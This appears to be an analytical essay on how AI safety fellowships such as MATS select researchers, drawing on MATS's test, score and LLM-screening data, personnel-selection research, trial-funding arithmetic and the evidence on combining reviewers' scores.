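MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* suggests shortening the test, because scores on its two parts correlated at 0.64 and the second part seemed to add little. But the total score is also more reliable when the parts agree. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a correlation of 0.64 gives the whole test a reliability of about 0.78, though the true figure is probably lower because both parts used the same scenario. Dropping half the test would make its scores less reliable. The first part alone predicted ranking as well as the whole test, so MATS might reasonably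 accept lower reliability to save applicants' time.

All of these figures concern mentors' choices. Streams decided whether to use the test, and MATS attributes the flagged applicants' low ranking rate to streams looking past their scores, which implies that mentors could see the results. The test may therefore have predicted mentors' choices partly by influencing them. Test-takers were also stronger to begin with. They had higher composite scores on average, and mentors ranked 26% of them, against 11% of other applicants. MATS warns that this makes the AUC too high, but it could just as easily be too low, because the calculation compares test-takers only with one another and weaker applicants are mostly missing.

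### What happened to the coding test

In three earlier cohorts, coding test scores predicted admission well but not mentor evaluations. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 between coding scores and overall mentor ratings, with 57 to 71 fellows in each cohort.

Better coders got lower ratings for mission alignment in all three MATS cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), although MATS describes the correlations with the four separate ratings as small and inconsistent. This may be because MATS would admit a mediocre coder who was clearly committed to safety, or a brilliant coder who was less committed, but seldom someone with neither quality. The two qualities would then be negatively correlated among the people it admitted, even if they were unrelated among applicants. This explanation is more likely than coding ability making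 people care less about AI safety.

For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS let 14 people with top coding scores advance even though they had missed the usual cut. Mentors ranked five of them and none of the 14 weakest applicants who had advanced normally, so MATS concludes that the exception added clear value. But the top coders' composite scores averaged 2.55, slightly above the average for everyone at that stage, and the comparison group's averaged 0.06, so the top coders would probably have done better even without any special talent for coding.

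Results from longer technical tests can also differ from other assessors' judgments. In a stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI, 87 applicants finished a five-hour take-home test in research engineering. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of only 0.05 between their test results and their composite scores. The six who received offers averaged 32 points, and the 80 rejected after the test averaged 22. Yet other mentors ranked 29% of those 80. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so the correlation among applicants in general is probably higher. The test also measured engineering more than taste, and other mentors may have wanted something else.

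The overview of the MATS analyses recommended dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. MATS's process for Winter 2027 still includes a coding assessment of three to five hours, though MATS may have changed what it measures. So far, the research-taste test has been shown only to predict whom assessors choose, which the coding test also did. MATS could first compare taste-test scores with mentor evaluations, but mentors don't rate taste, so it would need a new measure to find out whether the test assesses taste.

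### Evidence from other jobs

Psychologists have studied work tests and interviews in ordinary jobs for decades, usually by comparing candidates' scores with supervisors' later ratings. In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers against a common standard. In an unstructured one, they ask whatever seems useful. In the best-known summary of this research, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter (1998) rated work samples and structured interviews very highly as predictors of job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that earlier estimates of how well selection methods predict performance were mostly too high.

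| Method | Correlation with performance, 1998 | Revised, 2022 | Chance that the higher scorer of two is the better worker (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

The last column is calculated from the revised correlations, assuming that scores and performance follow a bell curve. Even the best method gets more than a third of such comparisons wrong.

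The revision concerns the usual correction for range restriction:

corrected correlation = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among employees, and u is the ratio of the spread of scores among applicants to the spread among employees. If r is 0.30 and u is 1.5, the corrected figure is 0.43. This correction makes sense if the employer used the test to choose those employees. But in many studies, researchers give a new test to people who already work at the firm. Because the test had no part in hiring them, their scores may vary nearly as much as applicants' scores do, and the right figure may be close to 0.30. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier summaries applied the large correction to both kinds of study. They conclude that selection methods are still useful but that their correlations with performance are "considerably lower than previously thought".

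Critics reply that the new estimates go too far the other way because they mostly leave out the correction. Current employees have already passed some kind of selection, and if it favoured the same qualities as the new test, their scores will vary less than applicants'. The true values may well lie between the two columns. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance?*, from SIOP, the professional society for this branch of psychology, highlights the finding that structured interviews may predict performance best. Employers can add structure to their interviews at little cost.

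Structured interviews may lose some of their advantage when used to assess researchers. An interviewer limited to a fixed list of questions can't follow up on a strange remark that might be the candidate's best idea, or probe a weakness specific to that candidate. University philosophy interviewers often press on one argument until it fails or improves, and research interviewers can do the same. A reasonable compromise is to start everyone on the same problem, follow up freely, and score the same qualities at the end. When mentors each run their own interviews, results can vary a lot. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who was interviewed by twelve mentors and accepted by five, which was unusually many for that cohort.

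The averages are also a poor guide to any particular test. *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* (2023), a commentary on the later work of Sackett's team, points out that a method of assessment differs from the quality it measures. One structured interview might measure how candidates interpret evidence and another mostly how confidently they speak, but both would appear in the table as structured interviews. The correlations are also probably higher than an alignment employer should expect, because supervisors in ordinary jobs can see fairly soon whether someone is doing well, while alignment research may take years to judge.

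### Tests when candidates have AI assistants

The 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI averaged 64.2 points on the MATS taste test, about the same as the 64.4 averaged by applicants with the top grade. Some of the flagged applicants may have been good researchers who would have scored well anyway. A more worrying explanation is that a language model could write a top answer to a test meant to measure human judgement. That seems at odds with the TASTE experiment, where most models were close to guessing, but there they had to choose between proposals. Models may be better at listing sensible hypotheses than at picking the one that matters, and a grading sheet that gives points for each hypothesis would reward the listing.

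The graders caught 24 people, but the number they missed is unknown. AI-written text was much more common in the general application. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that the detector Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%). Mentors ranked 5.1% of applicants whose explanation of their priorities looked AI-written, compared with 9.7% of those whose explanation looked human-written. MATS can't tell whether reviewers penalised the use of AI or received worse answers.

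A detector can miss AI text or wrongly flag human writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, which evaluates Pangram and three other detectors, argues that anyone using one should consider both error rates. Checking several answers per person makes a false accusation more likely. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human answers, about 4% of honest applicants who write four answers will have at least one flagged. MATS notes that people who use AI only to correct their English are especially at risk of being wrongly accused. A detector also examines only the wording, so it won't catch an applicant who asks a model for ideas and rewrites them by hand.

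Assessors' suspicion of AI-written text may not help much either. In the hiring study *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, about 60% of applicants relied on AI-generated text in their essays. Human screeners scored these applications lower than an algorithm did, although the official criteria didn't mention AI. Letting the algorithm screen alone raised hiring success by about 11 percentage points, or 73%. Giving human screeners its advice didn't improve hiring success, partly because they often overruled it. Applicants who are hired don't necessarily do good work afterwards, so the screeners could have been right about something the study didn't measure.

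Assessors have different rules on whether applicants may use language models. MATS's *Winter 2026* forbids applicants to use them to write any part of an application unless the form or test allows it. MATS monitors their use and may disqualify people who break the rule. Nanda encourages applicants to use models for code, writing and anything else, because he wants to know how well they will do research with the tools they would have in practice. He holds them responsible for the quality and rejects write-ups that read like careless AI output.

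Nanda's rule is more realistic, and it doesn't punish honest people for following it. It also changes what the test measures. If a model working alone scores 64, then two applicants who would have scored 45 and 60 without help can both submit a 64, and the assessor can't tell them apart. An assessor can find out how serious this problem is by giving the task to current models first, and can then give less credit for whatever the models produce easily. The assessor needs to repeat this check each round, since newer models may be able to do tasks that current ones can't.

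Giving everyone the same AI assistant removes differences in access. The coding test for MATS's autumn 2026 cohort included an assistant and focused on writing ways to evaluate a language model's output. The applicant who described the test found the assistant frustratingly bad and scored 435 out of 600, apparently near the bottom, but still got a place. A test with a weak assistant may partly measure patience with it. TasteVal, which also uses a shared coding agent, isolates test-takers' decisions better because they contribute nothing else.

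A short conversation after a take-home task is the easiest way to check whether the candidate made the decisions themselves. The assessor can change one result ("suppose the baseline had matched your method") and ask what the candidate would have done next. Someone who let a model make the decisions will find this difficult, but so will some nervous people who made their own, so the conversation should add to the mark for the written work and not replace it. It also takes up the assessor's time, which is manageable for a shortlist of 30 but not for 2,000 applications. MATS plans to work on a similar scale in its separate Residency programme, where only shortlisted applicants will have an interview or a paid work test.

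## Choosing beginners who have little to show

A first application to an alignment fellowship may list a degree, an online course and a two-weekend project. If the applicant has no papers, the shrinkage formula for short records just gives the average for comparable applicants. Few beginners know anyone in the field who could vouch for them. Only about one in nine applicants to MATS for summer 2026 named a referee from an AI safety organisation.

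There are also far more beginners than there used to be. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 878 completed applications for cohort 7.0 and 2,210 for summer 2026, three cohorts later (a few people applied twice). One assessor would need about nine working weeks to spend ten minutes on each of the summer 2026 applications.

Beginners may also still be developing their taste, so someone rightly rejected this year could merit acceptance next year. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Returning applicants made up 86 of the 189 people ranked, and MATS had presumably rejected most of them at least once.

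MATS attributes most of the difference to the early stages because returning applicants had better scores, but that can't be the whole explanation. Among empirical-track applicants who reached the streams, the two groups had nearly equal average scores (2.51 and 2.44), yet mentors ranked 25.9% of the returning applicants and 14.6% of the others. Returning applicants may have improved in ways the score didn't measure or learned how to apply, or the weakest may not have reapplied. MATS didn't record how anyone's earlier application had gone, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

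### The formula behind the MATS score

For summer 2026, a language model screened out 212 applicants and graded the rest against rubrics. On the empirical track, where fellows run experiments on AI models, a fixed formula combined the grades:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering makes up 50% of the technical grade, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. Relevance is 1.0 for experience that directly matches the applicant's chosen streams, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. Scores run from 0 to 4.

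Suppose a physicist gets 3.5 for research skills, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. If physics counts as distant, the score is 2.4, about average for those who reached the streams. The same grades in alignment research would give 3.1. This discount makes sense for knowledge of the field, which the physicist lacks, but less for judgement about experiments, which might carry over. The formula has no separate term for taste, and MATS kept its research-taste test out of the score.

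MATS chose the weights by judgement and later checked them against mentors' choices. In MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*, the official weights predicted which applicants mentors ranked with an AUC of 0.674, and weighting the five grades equally gave 0.675. Weights fitted to the data gave 0.71, with 57% on research skills, 23% on mathematics, 15% on software, 5% on soft skills and nothing on machine-learning engineering. The 0.71 is probably too high, because MATS fitted and tested those weights on the same 480 applicants. Adopting them would also only make the score match mentors' choices more closely, which is an improvement if the mentors choose well.

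The mentors don't all want the same thing either. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups the streams by subject. Scoring one standard deviation higher in mathematics roughly tripled an applicant's odds with the interpretability streams, but raised them by only about 16% with the streams on oversight and AI control (keeping a system safe even if it tries to misbehave), whose mentors cared more about software and soft skills. In its commentary, MATS calls those streams' weight on mathematics "strongly negative", but the figure in its table is small and positive. Mentors in streams that test models for dangerous capabilities ranked people with higher soft-skills grades slightly less often. A single score has to compromise between these preferences, so it will reject some people whom one group of mentors would have liked a lot.

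### Why the score looks better than it is

The score's AUC for being ranked falls from 0.82 over the whole empirical pool to 0.68 among those who reached the streams, because the score itself largely determined who got that far. Of the 1,536 unranked applicants, 892 (58%) never reached the streams, and ranked applicants had higher scores than these about 93% of the time. In the other 42% of comparisons, where mentors could have chosen either person, the ranked applicant had the higher score 68% of the time.

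MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* also divides the pool into fifths by score. The last column here is calculated from its figures.

| Score | Reached the streams | Ranked, of all | Ranked, of those who reached the streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 16% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Second | 30% | 2.7% | 9% |
| Middle | 31% | 3.0% | 10% |
| Fourth | 58% | 8.4% | 14% |
| Highest fifth | 100% | 28.7% | 29% |

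The last column shows that the score predicts mentors' choices, since they ranked people in the top fifth about twice as often as people in the next fifth. (MATS also claims that 60–70% of the top tenth were ranked, which is impossible if only 28.7% of the top fifth were.) But 22 of the 147 ranked applicants came from the bottom three-fifths. Some probably got through because they also applied to another track, and others because MATS made exceptions.

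As one exception, MATS advanced some people whose scores were too low but whom the model had recommended to a particular stream. There were 118 of them, not counting those recommended only to Neel Nanda's stream, and mentors ranked 13. That 11% compares with 19% of all empirical applicants at that stage. The exception was worth making if a stream can review nine applications for each person it wants.

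MATS nevertheless recommends a hard floor at the 30th to 40th percentile of those who reach the streams, and says this would exclude nobody with a real chance. But the table in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* shows that mentors ranked 33 of the 235 applicants in the bottom four-tenths, a quarter of everyone they ranked in that sample. The share of applicants ranked also varies sharply, from 30% in the third tenth to 2% in the fourth and 28% in the fifth. These differences are too large to be chance, so something other than the score affected whom mentors ranked. Nanda's trainees may explain part of the variation, since mentors ranked several who scored below the bar. A floor would have excluded them too.

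### How well the model's advice matched mentors' choices

The model that did the first screening also recommended whether each stream should advance or reject the applicant. Mentors could see these recommendations but didn't have to follow them. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares 9,143 recommendations with the streams' decisions, counting a person once for each stream they applied to.

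| Model's advice | Cases | Ranked by that stream |
|---|---|---|
| Strong advance | 2,058 | 5.9% |
| Lean advance | 6,282 | 2.1% |
| Lean reject | 801 | 0.7% |
| Strong reject | 2 | 0% |

The model had said "advance" for 251 of the 257 applicants whom streams ranked, or 97.7%. But it said "advance" in 91% of all cases, so random advice in the same proportions would have favoured about 91% of the ranked applicants. Of the applicants the model favoured, 3.0% were ranked, compared with 2.8% of all applicants. MATS calls the model's rejections "highly accurate" because mentors passed over 99% of those applicants, but mentors also passed over 97% of all applicants.

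The difference between "strong" and "lean" is more useful. Streams ranked applicants with a strong recommendation almost three times as often as those with a weak one, and treating the four grades as a score gives an AUC of about 0.64. That is close to the result for the research-taste test and has the same weakness, because mentors may have followed the advice they were shown. The model was also uneven across streams. It recommended no rejections in seven of the 46, and all six of its misses came from three. Using a model this lenient as a first screen does little harm, but it leaves nearly all the work to the mentors.

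### What predicts performance

Mentors hadn't yet rated the summer 2026 fellows when MATS ran its analyses, so nobody had checked the new score against performance.

The best available substitute is MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, in which application features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in mentors' ratings in three earlier cohorts of 57, 67 and 55 fellows. The usual correction for lucky fits in small samples, with n people and k features, is:

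adjusted share = 1 − (1 − share) × (n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

After adjusting for the number of features, the share of variance explained falls to 26% and 15% in the later two cohorts, which had about seven features each, and to roughly zero in the first, which had fewer. The later two figures correspond to correlations of about 0.5 and 0.4, which employers hiring for ordinary jobs would be pleased with. So MATS is perhaps too pessimistic when it calls fine distinctions among the best applicants "largely guesswork".

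Central reviewers had scored the applications in those later two cohorts, and replacing them with a model may have lost something. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, a language model sorted the experience in each old application into three levels of expertise. The number of items at each level explained 5% of the variance in mentors' ratings in one cohort and 6% in the other. Three features unrelated to the ratings would have explained about 4% and 5% by chance. The reviewers' four scores, for research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation, explained 16% and 18%, compared with about 5% and 7% expected by chance. MATS reasonably warns that the comparison is unfair, since the full 2026 rubric is much richer than a count. MATS could settle the question by running the full rubric on the old applications, for which it already has mentors'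 ratings.

Range restriction affects all of this, because mentors rate only the people MATS admitted. The same problem arises in *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, which found that a student group's scores for applicants to an introductory fellowship didn't predict how engaged they became. The group interviewed 37 people in autumn 2018 and 40 in summer 2020 for about 15 places, so range restriction could have hidden a real relationship. But in the spring rounds it interviewed 22 people each time and admitted most of them, so range restriction is a weaker explanation there.

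Mentors' ratings are also a blunt measure, because all four mostly reflect one overall impression. The figures in MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* imply an average correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 between pairs of ratings. Some of this correlation may be real, because people who know the field well tend to run better experiments in it. The rest is probably the halo effect. Saal (1980) describes studies of US Army personnel ratings from the early 1920s. The researchers attributed the poor accuracy of a single rater to general attitudes towards colleagues, and recommended averaging ratings from several people. That remedy is hard to apply at MATS, because fellows usually have only one mentor who knows their work well.

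The ratings may not even show whether selection has improved. Their average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, and MATS infers that changing the selection process won't raise quality much. But mentors probably compare each fellow with others they have known, so if every fellow got better, the mentors' standard for a 7 would rise too.

### The two kinds of error

An assessor can accept someone who turns out badly or reject someone who would have done well. The first error is easy to notice, because a project fails and a senior researcher loses months to it, but assessors almost never notice the second. Those who learn from experience will therefore mostly become more cautious, even if they were already too cautious.

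Alignment employers told MATS that they are short of supervisors, which is a decent reason for caution about hiring beginners. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* offers another explanation, that organisations often give recruitment to staff with no expertise in it, who avoid risks because they aren't sure what a good candidate looks like. The commenter thinks employers should plan for some bad hires. Both explanations could be true, and better recruiters would help only with the second.

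A fellowship can measure its wrongful rejections if it's willing to use some of its mentors' time. MATS's mentors never saw 1,399 of the summer 2026 applicants. MATS could have mixed a random sample of them into the applications that streams reviewed, without identifying them. The sample would need to be fairly large. If mentors ranked none of 50, the share they would have ranked could still be as high as 6%, or about 80 people. If they ranked none of 150, the limit would be 2%, or 28 people. The test would miss any good applicants whom mentors would also have wrongly rejected.

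Rejection does less damage if applicants learn how close they came to getting in. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* criticises many programmes for sending every rejected applicant the same letter. People who need another year of study get the same message as people who missed out only because places ran out. The latter should apply again soon, but some won't if they think they were far from getting in.

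### A cheap trial before a large commitment

Funders learn little about beginners from applications, but they can pay to find out more. They can give many people a short trial and continue supporting only those who do well, instead of deciding at the start who gets 15 months of support.

Suppose 100 people enter and 20 of them are strong, meaning they would become good independent researchers. A three-month trial costs $30,000 per person, and a one-year continuation costs another $120,000. After the trial, the funder continues with 80% of the strong entrants and mistakenly continues with 30% of the others, so it keeps 16 strong researchers and 24 others. The trials cost $3 million and the continuations $4.8 million, or about $488,000 for each strong researcher kept. Funding all 100 people for both the trial and the continuation would cost $15 million, or $750,000 for each of the 20 strong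 researchers. The table adds two other possibilities (all the numbers are invented).

| Policy | Strong kept | Others kept | Total cost | Cost per strong researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund everyone in full | 20 | 80 | $15.0m | $750,000 |
| Continue 80% of strong, 30% of others | 16 | 24 | $7.8m | $488,000 |
| Continue 95% of strong, 70% of others | 19 | 56 | $12.0m | $632,000 |
| The trial reveals nothing; continue half of each | 10 | 40 | $9.0m | $900,000 |

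The 80/30 policy loses four strong researchers and saves $7.2 million, or $1.8 million for each one lost. Whether that's a good exchange depends on what else the money could do. If there are plenty of similar entrants, the full $15 million would put 192 people through the trial and keep about 31 strong researchers, more than the funder would get without the policy. If there are only those 100 entrants, the funder can't replace the four it lost, and should be more lenient if it has money to spare.

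The trial doesn't have to be very informative to pay for itself. With p for the share of strong entrants, t and c for the costs of the trial and the continuation, and s and f for the shares of strong and other entrants who continue, a trial lowers the cost per strong researcher whenever:

s − f > t(1 − s) / (c(1 − p))

Here the right-hand side is about 0.06. If the funder continues with 80% of the strong entrants, it comes out ahead as long as it continues with fewer than 74% of the others. Most trials could probably meet that condition, but it would be harder if the trial cost as much as the continuation, or if mentors' time, which the example leaves out, were the main constraint.

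A trial also lets the funder take on less promising people. Suppose a strong researcher is worth $600,000 to the funder and the others are worth nothing. Funding someone in full is worthwhile only if their chance of being strong is above 25%. With a trial, the threshold falls to 16%, because most mistakes cost $30,000 instead of $150,000. An average entrant has a 20% chance of being strong, so they are worth a trial but not full funding from the start.

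A trial is also a risk for the person taking it. In the example, 60 of the 100 are looking for work after three months, including four who should have stayed. Someone with savings can take that risk more easily than someone with children or a visa that depends on their job.

### How long a trial should be

MATS already works roughly like this. Its fellowship lasts 12 weeks, and fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. About 75% continue, according to its guide for applicants (MATS, 2026). That matches the proportion under the lenient policy in the third row of the table, which loses few strong people but saves less money.

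MATS decides on extensions by asking for the mentor's endorsement and having reviewers assess the fellow's milestones, such as a research plan, without knowing whose they are. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, reviewers' scores for research plans correlated with mentors' ratings at only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts, and with later publications at about zero. If both the scores and the ratings measure something real, each adds information the other lacks, but the plan scores may be mostly noise. A research plan ought to show taste better than most documents, so it would be worth having two reviewers score each plan separately to see whether they agree.

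Some employers complain that three months is too short to show independence. This is plausible, because a fellow may spend the first weeks settling on a project with the mentor and the last weeks preparing a poster. That leaves little time to choose a problem alone, and none to see whether it was a good choice. The extension is better suited to showing independence, since MATS expects fellows to work with high autonomy by then.

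Other employers MATS interviewed wanted trials of only four weeks, which they thought would let them screen four or five times as many candidates. They accepted that shorter trials would produce less research, but a month is long enough to see how fast someone works and whether they fit the team.

A shorter trial also changes which errors the assessor makes. Suppose it costs $10,000, so the same $3 million pays for 300 entrants, 60 of them strong, and there are still 40 places afterwards. If strong entrants are again about 2.7 times as likely as others to continue, the funder keeps 16 strong researchers, as before, but turns away 44 instead of four. This might not matter to the funder, but it would matter to those 44 people and to anyone who wants the field to grow.

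### Anthropic Fellows and small career grants

Anthropic's fellowship is a longer and more expensive trial. It lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered each fellow $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $127,000 in total, not counting mentors' time. Over 35% of past fellows have joined the company full-time afterwards. An employer can justify this expense more easily than a charity can, because it gets research out of the trial and knows the person well by the time it makes an offer.

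Anthropic selected those cohorts through an application with references, technical assessments and interviews, and a research discussion. An anonymous candidate from September 2025 says in Glassdoor's *AI Safety Fellow Interview* (2025) that people who passed an online coding test would face two 55-minute live coding challenges and a 15-minute research brainstorm. That is one person's account, and Anthropic may have changed the process since. For the January 2027 cohort in its economics and policy workstream, Anthropic says it may ask for references later, which should help people who don't yet know anyone who could give one.

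If the candidate's account is typical, Anthropic spends far more of its interview time on execution than on taste. It likewise tells applicants that it cares much more about their "ability to execute on research" than about credentials, and it doesn't require a doctorate, earlier machine-learning experience or published papers. The emphasis on execution is sensible for this programme, because mentors propose the projects and fellows choose among them and shape them. For the same reason, four good months at Anthropic are better evidence that someone can carry out a project than that they can find one.

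Small career grants are nearly the reverse.

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows | Small career grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the decision | Graded application, references, often tests or interviews | References, coding assessments, interviews, research discussion | Mostly a written proposal and references |
| First commitment | 12 weeks | 4 months | Often 6 to 12 months |
| Who finds the problem | Usually fellow and mentor together | Mostly the mentor | The applicant |
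| Who watches the work | A mentor and a research manager | A mentor | Often nobody |
| What may follow | Extension of 6 to 12 months | Extension or a job | Another application |

A grant to a beginner depends most on the applicant's taste, and the funder has the least evidence of it. A funder could adapt the fellowships' approach by paying in stages. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, could have offered Adam Shimi $15,000 of the $60,000 he requested for the first three months and the rest after a review. The fund did something similar over a longer period by giving Alexander Turner three successive grants.

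Splitting a grant has a drawback that follows from Evan Hubinger's argument for "a sort of tenure". Someone who must impress a funder in March will pick a problem that can produce something by March, and will probably avoid the odd, slow ones that independent funding is supposed to make possible. People may also refuse to leave a job for three months' pay. The funder can reduce the pressure for quick results by reviewing the grantee's decisions instead. It could ask which problems they considered, what they expected to find and what they dropped, and continue the grant if their reasons were good, even if nothing had worked yet. To make leaving a job less risky, it could promise one or two months' pay to anyone whose grant it doesn't continue, which would add $5,000 to $10,000 to the cost of a failed trial at Shimi's rate.

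## Combining the opinions of several assessors

Experienced researchers often disagree about the same work, so most organisations ask more than one to assess it and need a rule for combining the opinions into one decision. They can average the scores, accept anyone whom at least one assessor strongly supports, require everyone to agree, or let one trusted person decide.

In an invented example, 100 people apply and 10 of them are good. Four assessors read every application separately, and each would say yes to 70% of the good applicants and 20% of the others. The table shows the expected results under each rule. Averaging yes-or-no votes just means requiring a certain number of yeses.

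| Rule | Good applicants accepted, of 10 | Others accepted, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| One trusted person decides | 7.0 | 18.0 |
| Average: at least two of four say yes | 9.2 | 16.3 |
| Average: at least three of four say yes | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| One enthusiast is enough | 9.9 | 53.1 |
| All four must agree | 2.4 | 0.1 |

Averaging the assessors' opinions works well here. If the organisation requires two yes votes, it finds more good applicants than a single assessor would and makes slightly fewer mistakes. If it requires three, it finds nearly as many good applicants as a single assessor would and makes about a seventh as many mistakes.

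The enthusiast rule accepts almost every good applicant whom the other assessors misjudge, as intended, but about five-sixths of the people it accepts aren't good. A consensus rule rejects nearly all the weak applicants but also three-quarters of the good ones, and each extra assessor makes it stricter.

The table slightly understates the case for the trusted person, who may know more than any of the four and can use knowledge that doesn't fit into a score. One person is also quicker, and everyone knows who is responsible. But the organisation is exposed to all of that person's errors, and nobody is in a position to notice them.

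### Errors that averaging leaves in

The table assumes that the assessors make unrelated mistakes. If they always made the same ones, four yeses would tell the organisation no more than one, and every row would read 7 and 18. Real assessors fall somewhere in between. Each score is the sum of three parts:

score = quality + shared error + individual error

When n assessors average their scores, the variance of the individual error shrinks to 1/n of its size, as luck does over several papers. The shared error stays as it was. If Q, S and I are the variances of the three parts, the average correlates with quality as follows:

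correlation = √(Q / (Q + S + I/n))

In the next table, quality has a variance of 1 and each assessor's error has a variance of 2.5. In the last column, the assessors share a fifth of that error.

| Assessors averaged | Correlation if all error is individual | Correlation if a fifth of it is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.82 |

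The shared error is also hard to spot because it makes the assessors agree. Two assessors' scores would correlate at 0.43 in the last column but only 0.29 in the middle one, so a funder that checked only agreement would prefer the worse panel.

If all four assessors trained in the same lab and learned there to distrust a certain method, adding a fifth from that lab would raise the correlation from 0.71 to 0.73. Adding an outsider who made equally large but different mistakes would raise it to 0.76.

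Averaging can also add errors. A specialist who spots a fatal flaw gets the same weight as each of the three generalists who missed it. If harsh assessors read some applications and lenient ones read others, an applicant's average depends partly on which assessors they got. Rescaling each assessor's scores to the same mean and spread helps if each has read enough applications. Work that everybody mildly likes can also score higher than work that one assessor loves and the others dismiss.

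### Rejected papers with one enthusiastic reviewer

Some funders worry enough about that last error to let one reviewer overrule the panel. Since 2017, Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in one of its programmes a vote that guarantees funding for one proposal. The US National Science Foundation has proposed trials of the same idea, known as a golden ticket. Supporters think a lone enthusiast has often seen merit that averaging the scores would hide, but the enthusiast may instead have made the largest error in the applicant's favour. If four assessors' scores are equally noisy, the highest will overrate the applicant by about one standard deviation of the individual error, on average.

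Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the idea on ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. The study covers 10,625 rejections from 2017 to 2024, excluding 2020. Wang simulated adding a few places each year under different selection rules, then compared how often other researchers cited the chosen papers over the next two years. A paper's citation percentile is its position among all that year's submissions, with 100 the most cited.

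Wang measured unusual enthusiasm by the gap between a paper's two highest scores, adjusted for the average score and the number of reviewers. The table gives the results when the extra places equal 10% of the papers accepted that year.

| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
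| Highest single score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Most disagreement | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Papers chosen by average score ranked 7.75 percentile points higher than papers chosen for one reviewer's unusual enthusiasm (interval 4.35 to 11.09). The advantage is real but modest. A random paper from the first group would be cited more than a random paper from the second roughly 58% of the time.

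Choosing papers by their highest single score did nearly as well as choosing by the average, but a paper with one very high score usually has a good average too. When Wang adjusted the highest score for the average, it did no better than a lottery. Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers from the same year with the same average and the same number of reviewers. In each pair, one paper but not the other had a reviewer who scored it above the estimated bar for acceptance. The two groups' citations differed by only 0.17 percentile points.

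The study has several limits for anyone choosing researchers:

- The reviewers judged finished papers, not people or plans, and citations partly reflect popularity.
- Wang could trace citations for only 69.8% of the rejections. The ranking of the rules survived three different guesses about the rest, but without any guess the missing papers could have changed the result.
- The enthusiasm rule matched a lottery to within five points when the extra places equalled 10% of acceptances. At 5% the data were too thin to say.
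- The outcome is an average, while a funder who uses golden tickets is hoping for a rare great success.

The ICLR reviewers also had no real tickets to use. Someone who gets one a year might save it for a case where they know something the others don't, such as how a candidate behaved when a project went wrong. The results are good evidence against treating one high score as a sign of hidden merit, but weaker evidence about cases where a former supervisor can explain the high score.

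The nearest evidence on real discretion comes from ARPA-E, a US energy research agency whose programme directors choose projects themselves. In a study Wang cites, Goldstein and Kearney found that the directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about, and that these projects did not do significantly worse in the short term. So one informed person can apparently pick divisive projects without much harm, though the study didn't compare the directors' choices with choices based on average reviewer scores.

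### How many assessors, and whether they should talk

Four assessors may be about enough. Sorrell and colleagues, whose 2018 study Wang summarises, examined 1,561 outside reviews of 280 grant applications. The average review score predicted the funding board's decision with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for a single reviewer's score, and adding reviewers beyond four brought no material gain. This fits the earlier table, where going from one assessor to four helps much more than going from four to eight. But the scores were tested against the board's decision, and boards usually read the reviews before deciding, so the study doesn't show that four reviewers find better research.

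Two reviewers seem too few. Mayo and colleagues found that even a competition's best-ranked proposal would have had a 9% to 35% chance of missing out on funding, depending on which two reviewers were chosen. Larger panels don't remove the problem for proposals near the cut-off. Graves and colleagues simulated different draws of reviewers for 2,705 Australian applications and found that 59% of the 620 funded ones would sometimes have been rejected. Only 9% of all applications were funded every time.

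One response is to choose by lottery among candidates whom the scores can't separate. In one scheme run by the Health Research Council of New Zealand, reviewers first remove the weak applications and a lottery then picks the winners. The council's applicants favour this by about two to one. An alignment fellowship could fill its last ten places the same way, which would at least save the hours that assessors spend arguing over these candidates.

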